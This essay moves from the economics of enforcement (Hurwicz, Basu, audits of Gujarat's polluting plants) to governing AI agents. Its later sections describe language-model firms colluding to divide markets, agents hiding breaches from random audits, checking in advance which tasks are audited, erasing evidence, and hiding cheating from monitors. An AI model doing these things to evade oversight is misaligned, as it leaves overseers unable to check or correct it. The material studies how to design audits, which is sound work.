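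Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that their Haifa result might extend to taxes, since people could read an announcement of tougher enforcement in different ways. In Denmark, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, so any crowding out was smaller than the deterrent effect. But those letters threatened checks backed by existing penalties, whereas a tax office trying to repeat the Haifa result would have to tell taxpayers that they risked at most a small, fixed fee for cheating.

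## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who checks the checkers

A tax office that commits to auditing 11% of returns still needs inspectors to audit them. A taxpayer who would lose 100 if an inspector reported him would rather pay the inspector 50 to report nothing. Raising the penalty to 200 also raises the bribe he is willing to pay. If the office hires supervisors to watch the inspectors, the inspectors can share the bribe with them, so someone has to watch the supervisors too.

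Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing economic rules, devoted his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. He began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because her husband couldn't trust the guards either. Some five centuries earlier, Plato had a character call it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's view seems to require an endless series of guardians, and Hurwicz noted that there may not be enough guardians even if each one watches several people.

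Hurwicz disagreed with economists who say that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by deviating alone. He objected that the usual models let players choose only among legal moves, while in what he called the *true game* people can also make illegal ones, such as taking a bribe. He counted a rule as successfully enforced only if illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. An account of enforcement therefore has to include the enforcers' own illegal moves.

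### What a law changes

The usual economic model of law amounts to the deterrence condition and takes the chance of a fine as given. Basu (2018), in *The Republic of Beliefs*, objects that a legislature that bans something has only put ink on paper, which can't catch or fine anyone. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, an extract from the book, he asks why a new speed limit should make drivers slow down, or make a traffic warden go after those who don't.

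Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) generalize this objection in *Laws and Authority*. They imagine one game that includes everyone and everything anyone can physically do. People can pick up an object or lock up a thief with or without a law against theft, and the physical results are the same. If people care only about those results, any conduct that is an equilibrium with the law is also an equilibrium without it. The law is then *cheap talk*, meaning a statement that doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs.

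Cheap talk can still change what people do if it changes what they expect others to do. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, a driver gains 1 from speeding and loses 2x in expected penalties, where x is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The penalty depends on x because a lone speeder is easier to catch than one among thousands. Nobody wants to speed if everyone else obeys, since the expected penalty is then 2, but everybody speeds if everyone else does, since the expected penalty falls to zero. A driver obeys if he expects more than half of the others to obey, and announcing a limit can create that expectation.

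The same reasoning applies to officials. Basu sets out a game in which two people face a prisoner's dilemma and a third player's choice determines whether defecting carries a fine of 2. It is natural to read the third player as a police officer. The payoffs below are those of the two citizens, followed by the officer's:

| | Officer doesn't fine | Officer fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both citizens comply | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
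| Only the first breaks the rule | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both break the rule | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

In one equilibrium, both citizens comply and the officer is prepared to fine violators. In another, both break the rule and he does nothing. The law can help people settle on the first by making it a *focal point*, an outcome people choose because they expect others to do the same. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Myerson (2009) also allows for focal points in Hurwicz's theory.

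However, the good equilibrium depends on the officer choosing before he knows what the citizens have done. Once he has seen a breach, he gets 2 for ignoring it and only 1 for imposing the fine. If he can wait to see what the citizens do, they will expect him to ignore breaches, and both will break the rule. He needs another reason to impose the fine, such as a superior who would dismiss him for ignoring breaches, and the superior in turn needs a reason to dismiss him.

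Mailath and colleagues answer that officials can enforce the rules on one another, with no enforcer outside the system. If everyone expects people to pay a tax of 12.27% of their income, judges jail those who don't pay, and other officials dismiss or jail any judge or jailer who refuses to cooperate. But mutual expectations can also sustain neglect of a law. For many years Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives, while shops sold them openly and no official intervened.

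Mailath and colleagues concede that laws may also work through guilt, which would change people's payoffs directly. Their argument doesn't predict which laws officials will enforce. That depends on factors such as who pays the officials and who can dismiss them, and an experiment in India changed these arrangements.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and they allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

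Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards achieved very little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Lenient auditors got more work, so they had reason to build a reputation for leniency. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them, so auditors had little to fear from making them up. Despite a strict law, the situation was much like the bad equilibrium in Basu's game.

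The regulator and the researchers tried a different arrangement for two years, 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
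- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

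For these rules to work, auditors had to know that someone might repeat their measurements, and plants had to expect that the regulator would now receive fairly accurate reports, but nobody had to judge anyone's honesty.

### False reports and actual pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors' reports put the share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points. These figures compare the two randomly chosen groups at the same time.

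The readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, show how auditors had been cheating. Under the old rules, they reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range. Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of plants in the range and the re-checks found 14%, so auditors probably still made up some readings.

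About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against this cap because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

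The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator had penalized plants in the past. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. More truthful audits raised p for every plant, but S remained small for plants only slightly over the limit, so they had little reason to pay for cleaner equipment.

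### Which part of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, re-checks or bonuses. But several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme, or from auditors having more money to spend on their work.

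The bonuses began only in the second year, which gives some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the new rules fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. The plants probably hadn't become that much dirtier over the new year, so it seems that auditors had still been understating pollution and now did so less. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random. They also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may have made them more careful even without the money.

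The evidence on re-checks is more limited. When the colleges started visiting plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently been re-checked at those plants began to report more accurately. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative.

The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, re-checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor gained by being lenient. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but paid them less than the cost of measuring, the auditors could not have afforded to measure properly. If the researchers had paid more without checking anything, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some back to the plants.

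Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at about $7,300, but they stress that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Re-checking at random

Random re-checks keep the total amount of checking small, even with an endless series of checkers. Suppose each level re-checks a fifth of the work of the level below. A thousand audits then need 200 re-checks, 40 checks of those, 8 checks of the 40, and one or two more. Even if the series never ended, the total would be only 1,250, including the original audits. At every level, a checker who takes a bribe has a one in five chance of getting caught, so the loss from getting caught must be at least five times the bribe to deter them.

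But a plant that has bribed its auditor can save money in the same way, because it needs to bribe a re-checker only if one turns up, which happens one time in five. Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

In Gujarat, the series of checkers ended with the researchers. They raised the money for the central fund, assigned the auditors and needed accurate readings for their study. Hurwicz used the word *intervenors* for people who want a rule to work and have the power to discourage misconduct by lower-level guardians. A regulator that ran the scheme without the researchers would need its own reasons to keep paying for re-checks.

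The trial also showed that audit firms that reported fairly honestly at plants where they expected re-checks kept understating pollution at plants where they expected none. Random checks therefore have to cover every place where an auditor might cheat, and auditors have to know this.

### Enforcers who watch one another

Hurwicz described a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The first also watches the third, so no fourth guard is needed. Hurwicz assumed that being watched makes a guard honest, but if it doesn't, the three can divide the treasure among themselves.

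Something like this happened in a government agency he described, where staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt staff arrested, which advanced the officials' careers and spared them possible blame for the corruption. Mutual watching worked here because some of the watchers had more to gain from exposing the scheme than from joining it.

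Voters can also complete a circle of supervision, in which the police watch citizens, elected politicians supervise the police, and citizens can vote out politicians who tolerate corruption. But this protects only people whose treatment most voters care about. Mailath and colleagues recall that for decades in parts of the United States, a white mob could hang a black man for speaking his mind to a white man. Murder was illegal, but if a police officer had arrested the killers, a jury would probably have refused to convict them. Hurwicz gives Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as another law that officials never effectively enforced.

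Even separate branches of government can fail together. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned native-born Japanese Americans and took their property, although the constitution guaranteed due process. Mailath and colleagues observe that the whole court system, including the Supreme Court, behaved as if the law were different. A judge who applied the written law would have had to expect the other enforcers to ignore the ruling.

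### Enforcers with a reputation to lose

The judge in the model of the Champagne fairs refrained from extorting bribes because he would have lost his fees. Gujarat's auditors depended on their reputations too, but with the opposite result. Traders paid the judge to find out the truth about strangers, whereas most plants were paying for a favourable report about themselves. A reputation keeps an enforcer honest only if those who pay for the work want it done honestly. (Proposals to license auditors of AI companies also have to settle who pays them.)

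Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have the same problem when the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The incentive doesn't always favour leniency, since Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in separate work that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

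Courts need people to obey their rulings, though they don't have to please clients as auditors do. Mailath and colleagues model a court that knows how many drivers are reckless, but the drivers don't. Reckless drivers always speed, and prudent ones obey a speed limit as long as they expect most others to. When two thirds of drivers are reckless, the court may still want to announce a limit, because the roads become safer if the prudent third slow down. But everyone would then see most drivers ignoring the limit, and prudent drivers would never obey the court again. If the court gives the next case at least two thirds as much weight as the present one, it does better to announce nothing.

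Mailath and colleagues think the Supreme Court faced a similar choice over the wartime internment. It could declare the policy unconstitutional and perhaps be ignored, or protect its authority by making a dubious decision. A court that protects its authority this way is most likely to give in when powerful people are determined to break the law, which is also when their victims most need its help.

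## Language-model firms fined for dividing a market

A computer program might be a better enforcer than Gujarat's auditors or a court that fears for its authority, because it can't be bribed and has no career to protect. Pierucci and colleagues propose putting such a program in charge of AI agents. It would treat each agent as a black box, evaluating what the agent does without needing to know its aims. In January 2026 the same group, with M. Bracale Syrnikov as lead author, published a test of the idea in which language models ran competing firms and the program fined them when they seemed to be dividing the market.

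### How a governance graph works

In a governance graph, every agent has a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Arrows between the standings show which changes are possible. Each arrow specifies the evidence that triggers the change, the penalty, and how long the penalty lasts. Agents that behave well for long enough can follow some arrows back to good standing.

A public file, the *manifest*, sets all of this out. A detector called the *Oracle* compares the agents' conduct with the manifest, and a second component, the *Controller*, imposes and logs the penalties. The Controller can do only what the manifest lists, so an agent can work out the penalty for a breach beforehand.

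The smallest graph has two standings, active and suspended. It is easy to understand, but a minor pricing anomaly leads to the same suspension as systematic fraud. Adding warnings and fines allows a more proportionate response, but the designer then has more settings to get wrong.

Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction between norms and rules from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. "Firms must not divide the market" is a norm, and adding "or else they pay a fine" makes it a rule. On this account, prompts and safety training give a model only norms. People often follow norms out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents, so they want governance to depend entirely on penalties.

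They also argue that checking one set of rules instead of every agent saves more work as the number of agents grows. Two agents that each behave well alone may still misbehave together, so checking 100 agents from the inside would mean examining 4,950 pairs as well as the agents themselves. With a graph, the designer would check the rules once, and the program would keep track of 100 standings. The claim that one check is enough seems too strong, because the designer has to confirm that the penalties exceed what agents could gain from a breach, and that gain depends on which agents are present and what they can do together. The test involved only two firms at a time.

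### How two firms divide a market

In *Cournot competition*, named after the economist who described it in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The test copied a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues with two firms and two products. In that experiment, each product sells for 100 minus half the number of units on the market. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and Firm 2's costs are the other way round.

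In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces. Each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

Now suppose that Firm 1 makes only A and Firm 2 makes only B. Each firm has a monopoly and makes 60 units, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market gains each firm about 356 a round at the customers' expense. But Firm 1 could earn another 200 that round by also making 20 units of B. The division lasts only if the firms expect retaliation or don't notice the opportunity.

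In Lin and colleagues' experiment, language models with costs like these quickly divided the market almost completely. Nobody had told them to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages.

### The detector, the fines and the three conditions

The Oracle in Pierucci and colleagues' test is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds and doesn't use a language model. It looks for four signs in the public market data:

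- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- the gap between the firms' outputs stays very small for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

For the third sign, the program adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Two equal firms score 0.5 and a monopoly scores 1. In the example, competition gives 0.54 and complete division gives 1.

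Penalties rise in steps, starting with a warning that carries no fine. Fines then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the Controller removes the firm from the market for a few rounds. A firm that shows none of the warning signs for two rounds earns a credit that it can use to reduce its fine.

In the example, a 35% fine takes 630 from a firm that earns 1,800. By the deterrence condition, this outweighs the gain of 356 if the detector catches at least 57% of the rounds in which the firms divide the market. With a 100% fine, catching one round in five is enough. But a firm that is losing all its profit can't earn more in that round by changing its output. Its only reason to change is the chance of recovering its good standing, so the deterrent must include a way to recover it.

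Pierucci and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no governance and tried to maximise profit. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. The notice warned that the firms might be monitored but set no penalty. In the third, the Oracle and Controller were active, and every prompt contained a notice about the firm's current standing.

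The firms ran on three of the lighter models of 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of these six pairings played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 per condition.

### What happened to collusion

The researchers gave each run a *collusion tier* from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far market concentration and specialisation exceeded their levels in the Nash equilibrium. Complete division in the example counts as tier 4.

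Without governance, the average tier was 3.1, and half of all runs were severe. With the written prohibition, the average was 3.0, and 44% of runs were severe. With enforcement, the average fell to 1.8, and 5.6% of runs were severe. Another 19% were in tier 3, so enforcement reduced market division but did not end it.

The averages for each pairing were:

| Firms | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
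|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the tier in all six pairings. If it had no effect, all six would change in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. This figure assumes the pairings are independent, but they share three models. Still, the reductions are large, and none is close to zero.

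The small average effect of the written prohibition hides a sharp difference between models. Two Grok firms divided the market noticeably less when they had read it, while two GPT-5 Mini firms divided it more. The results therefore support the claim that a prohibition is unreliable better than the claim that it does nothing. (In an experiment with coding agents, a written rule did work.)

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. In the model of the Champagne fairs, the threat of a judgment is enough, and nobody ever pays one. The language-model firms often began to divide the market despite the threat of penalties, and the first penalty took effect around round five on average. The lower tiers therefore probably resulted more from correction after a breach than from deterrence beforehand.

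### Was it the fines or the notices?

The notices listed what the program was monitoring, whether the firm was under review, what penalties it faced and how its rival stood. They also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and avoid lasting market division. A model that followed this advice would have lowered its tier even if money had no effect on its choices.

One notice suggests that firms could receive advice about recovering from a penalty long after their last fine. In round 25, a GPT-5 Mini firm received a notice that described it as penalised and included advice on how to recover, although it had gone thirteen rounds without a fine. The notice listed its latest penalty as $1,442 in round 11.

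The written prohibition isn't an adequate comparison for these notices, because it never changed and gave no feedback on the firm's own conduct. Separating the effect of the notices from that of the fines would take at least two more conditions, one in which firms receive the notices but pay no fines, and another in which they lose the money but see only a line in their accounts. Pierucci and colleagues varied parts of the institution, such as how prominent the fines were, but they don't report the results. They also tried several versions of the institution before choosing one for the final runs, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text.

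*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives somewhat better evidence that money matters. Its experiment had two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices instead of quantities. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A warning in the prompt brought prices down only part of the way. Subtracting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third firm that set random prices lowered them further. Garra's warning worked better than the prohibition in the market-division test, but in both experiments changing incentives did more than changing instructions.

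Money may matter less if the firms weren't running a cartel. In a cartel, each member keeps to the arrangement because the others would punish it for cheating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that prices and profits can't show whether anyone would punish a cheater. They copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished the cut. The others mostly followed simple habits, some of which kept prices high.

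Tran and Yu didn't test market division, but the same doubt applies to it. A model that always makes the product it can make most cheaply will end up in a high tier without colluding with its rival. A notice to diversify might be enough to change this, while stopping a real cartel would require penalties that outweigh its profits. Both cases produce the same tier, so we can't tell from the tier which one the program corrected.

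### Collusion the detector would miss

The Oracle uses the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, that determine the tier. Firms that learned to satisfy the Oracle would therefore also get a good grade, whether or not their customers were better off.

In the example, the competitive outputs are 47 and 27 units. If both firms gradually cut them to 38 and 22, the price rises to 70, the same as under complete division, and each firm earns 1,580 instead of 1,444. But the firms' market shares and each firm's product mix hardly change, so the run would count as tier 0, "no evidence". The Oracle might detect a large cut by both firms in the same round, but all four tests could miss small cuts made in different rounds.

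The written prohibition explicitly banned this kind of output restriction, but the tier doesn't measure it, and the profit figures don't show whether it happened. Total profit fell by 16% with enforcement, but probably partly because of the fines themselves. Average prices would have been more informative, but the main results don't include them.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose deliberately searching for such loopholes. They also suggest using the institution's penalties to train future models. Such training might teach models to collude by cutting output together, because this is profitable and the detector misses it.

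### Who guarantees the detector?

Like Gode and Sunder's trading software, the program has no incentive to skip its checks. To let outsiders verify which rules it applied, the researchers record a digital fingerprint of the manifest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The log links each penalty to that fingerprint and to the evidence for the penalty. This makes it hard to change the rules secretly afterward, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are good.

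People still choose the thresholds, supply the data and decide whether to run the program. The operator of an online marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale might earn more when prices are high, and could set the thresholds so loosely that the Oracle rarely finds anything. The log would still be accurate, even though enforcement was weak. In the experiment, the researchers did not profit from high prices, and the simulated market supplied the true quantities. A real marketplace would need someone independent to choose the thresholds and check the data, which again raises the question of who pays that person.

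### When the agents have to punish each other

Language models could also enforce the rules themselves, without a central program. Researchers study this with the *public goods game*. In a common version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. In experiments, people typically give about half their tokens at first and gradually less after that. Contributions rise if players can pay one token to take three from another player.

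*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a language model at a time. In every round, each copy chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with rewards and punishments more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people in a similar experiment. o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, chose that group only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average.

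The researchers conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, since o1-mini often explained correctly why contributing wasn't in its interest. But a medium-effort version of o3-mini, another reasoning model, always joined the group with sanctions and never gave less than a quarter of its tokens. Two of the five reasoning models played only one run each, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

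Successful groups hardly ever punished anyone. People in the earlier experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas Llama-3.3-70B used 0.06 and GPT-4o used none. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, so two agents that rewarded each other lost nothing. Llama's groups may have cooperated because of these rewards, or because the model tends to contribute anyway. Because these groups punished so rarely, their results are not good evidence that models respond to punishment.

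The most direct test is in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), which ran the four-player game with and without a punishment stage, using six sizes of the older open model Qwen 2.5. Punishment lowered last-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas in the human experiments it raises them by about 12 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. This reverses the deterrence condition, because the expected loss falls on those who keep the norm. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but contributions still fell slightly. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" didn't consistently improve results.

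The result comes from one model family and a working draft by a single researcher, and the software recorded as zero any punishment it couldn't read. The agents may also simply not have known there was a penalty to avoid. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions the punishment stage, so an agent may have seen only that it earned less than before. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) instead asks each agent to consider whether punishment is worthwhile "to enforce cooperation", which suggests to the agent what punishment is for.

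Teo's finding is compatible with the market-division test, where a program chose targets by published rules and told each firm why it had been targeted. But the finding suggests that replacing the program with a group of similar models might not produce the same result. Researchers could test how much the explanations matter by keeping the penalties fixed and changing only what the agents learn about them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a suitable setting, a public goods game for language models in which the experimenter can adjust how transparent punishment is. The game also includes managers and elections, so the agents can compete for the enforcer's job.

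## Auditing AI agents that can hide what they did

The program that fined the language-model firms always had the right figures, because the simulated market supplied them and the firms couldn't change them. But an agent that works on a company's real computers may be able to alter the records an auditor later reads. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines when random audits can still keep such an agent within its rules. The paper uses the answer to explain what went wrong when agents in an OpenAI test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

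In the model, a *provider* runs the agent, writes its objective, sets the penalty, and commits to auditing a set share of tasks, picked at random. The agent knows this share and chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised way of doing its task. If it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the breach. The provider's commitment removes the problem in the basic inspection game, where the inspector has no reason to inspect once everybody complies, but someone still has to make the provider keep its promise.

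### Why more audits lead to better hiding

Suppose an agent loses 100 if an audit finds a breach. An audit finds every breach that the agent hasn't hidden. The agent can spend 3 to hide a breach, which cuts the chance that an audit finds it to one in five. Agents' gains from a breach are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

At an audit rate of 3%, an open breach costs an agent 3 on average. A hidden one costs 3 for the hiding plus 0.6 in expected penalties, so hiding isn't worthwhile. At 10%, an open breach costs 10 and a hidden one only 5:

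| Audit rate | Average cost of an open breach | Average cost of a hidden breach | Agents that break the rules | Chance of catching each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 3.6 | 85% | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 75% | 2% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 55% | 6% |
| 85% | 85 | 20 | none | – |

Raising the audit rate from 3% to 10% deters the agents that gain between 3 and 5 from a breach. The others keep breaking the rules but now hide it, so each is less likely to be caught. Out of 1,000 agents, the number that break the rules drops from 850 to 750, while the number caught drops from about 26 to 15. A provider that counted only the agents it caught would greatly overestimate how much the extra audits had reduced breaches.

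Gans and Holden prove that more auditing never reduces hiding among the agents that keep breaking the rules. The catch rate may fall or rise, as it does in the example between 10% and 30%. Each remaining offender can also do more damage to outsiders, for instance by tampering with someone else's records to cover a breach. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical model of the July break-in, similarly concludes that agents have a strong incentive to attack an audit that they believe in and can reach.

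### What it takes to deter every agent

The example follows from a version of the deterrence condition that allows for hiding:

a × r × S ≥ g − c

Here a is the chance of an audit, r is the chance that the evidence survives the agent's attempt to hide it, and c is the amount that hiding it subtracts from the agent's gain. The chance of getting caught, p, is now a × r. If there are several ways to hide a breach, the condition has to hold for each of them.

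For the agent with the most to gain, a × S must be at least (20 − 3) ÷ 0.2 = 85, so the provider has to audit 85% of tasks if the penalty is 100, but only 1% if it is 8,500. Becker argued in 1968 that large penalties could replace most inspection in this way. This has limits with people, because a court can't take more than an offender owns, and workers who risked ruin over a single audit would demand higher pay. A provider that writes its agent's objective faces neither limit. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can then deter every type of agent if three conditions hold.

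Evidence of a breach has to survive the agent's attempt to hide it. If the agent can erase all the evidence, r is zero, and so is the left side of the inequality. An agent that gains 20 from a breach and loses 12 by erasing the evidence comes out 8 ahead, however often the provider audits and however large the penalty. To deter the breach, the provider has to protect the records, raise the loss from erasing them above 20, or reduce the gain from a breach below 12. It can't assume that the agent loses much by hiding a breach, because an agent that does so on the provider's own computers may lose nothing.

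The agent also must not be able to find out in advance which tasks the provider will audit. Suppose the provider audits 1% of tasks with a penalty of 8,500, and an agent that gains 20 from breaking the rules can find out for 2 whether its task will be audited. It behaves on the audited tasks and breaks the rules on the rest, which earns it an average of 0.99 × 20 − 2 = 17.8 per task. It never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty changes nothing. The provider would have to audit at least 90% of tasks to make the information not worth getting. Rare audits with severe penalties are the easiest to defeat this way. A provider can avoid the problem by waiting until the agent has finished its tasks and then choosing at random which ones to audit.

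Finally, the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task. Many automated tests of AI agents only disqualify an agent that cheats, so it loses no more than the reward it would have earned.

The provider can also randomize the scoring. Suppose honest work scores 60 with either a lenient or a strict grader, while a shortcut scores 100 with the lenient grader and 20 with the strict one. If the provider picks the grader by coin toss, both methods average 60. An agent that dislikes uncertain scores will prefer honest work, and the provider can train it to dislike them. Gans and Holden show that a strong enough dislike deters the shortcut only if the shortcut scores worse than honest work, after subtracting what the agent gives up to hide it, under the grader that would expose it. An agent that takes the shortcut anyway has at least as much reason to hide it as before.

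### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no authorised solution, so an agent can only cheat or stop. Suppose cheating earns 10, stopping earns nothing, and an agent caught cheating forfeits only the 10. If p is the probability of detection, deterrence requires p × 10 ≥ 10, so cheating is deterred only if detection is certain.

If the agent earns a credit of 4 for stopping and reporting that it can't solve the task, cheating gains it only 6, and a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter it. With a credit of 8, 20% is enough. The credit works even when evidence is weak, because it reduces g without changing p or S. But a generous credit can lead an agent to give up too soon. With a credit of 8, an agent with a 70% chance of solving a task honestly would rather stop, because trying would earn it only 7 on average. The provider would have to audit some of the stops as well.

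After a breach, the provider wants the agent to report it and stop, so the penalty for confessing must be fairly mild. But if it is too mild, the agent can break the rules, confess and still profit. For example, suppose a breach gains the agent 10 and it would lose 6 on average by carrying on in secret. It confesses only if the penalty for confessing is below 6, but a penalty below 10 doesn't deter the breach. Gans and Holden propose a larger penalty for carrying on. If the agent would lose 12 on average by carrying on, a penalty of 11 for confessed breaches deters the breach and still gives the agent a reason to confess if one occurs. This works only if the agent can't easily carry on without leaving evidence.

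### What is a penalty for a model?

The game-theoretic model treats S as an amount that the agent prefers not to lose. For a language model, S could stand for several things. One is a deduction from the score in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards high-scoring actions. The provider can make this deduction as large as it likes, but the language model loses nothing for a breach once it is deployed. The penalty affects its behaviour then only if training has already made breaches less likely.

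Rare penalties are hard to learn from in this way. If 1% of tasks are audited and evidence survives hiding one time in five, audits find one hidden breach in 500. The other 499 are rewarded, so training reinforces both the breach and the hiding. A person can read about a severe penalty and avoid it, but a model that learns only from its own scores has to receive it first. Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the odds, and concede that a nominal penalty may not change how the agent ranks its options. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, cite earlier work in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. A provider could audit every task during training, but the model might then behave well only where it expects that much checking.

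A provider can also suspend an agent or restrict what it can use. In the model of the Champagne fairs, a merchant paid his debts to protect future trade worth 720. An agent has a similar reason to behave only if its objective includes later tasks. If training rewarded it for one task at a time, suspension stops it from doing more damage but doesn't deter it. The company that uses the agent loses money when the agent loses access, so the company may respond to the penalty even when the agent doesn't.

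The easiest penalty to impose is a warning in the agent's instructions. It takes nothing from the agent, so it can work only if training has made the model respond to such words, and the model may respond for reasons other than fear of a penalty. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told some agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. Those agents posted about their own tasks twice as often. Most of the posts reported a faulty test, and several addressed "the team lead". The paper suggests that the agents may have treated the auditor as an audience rather than a threat. They also cheated slightly less, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

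### An announced audit in a coding test

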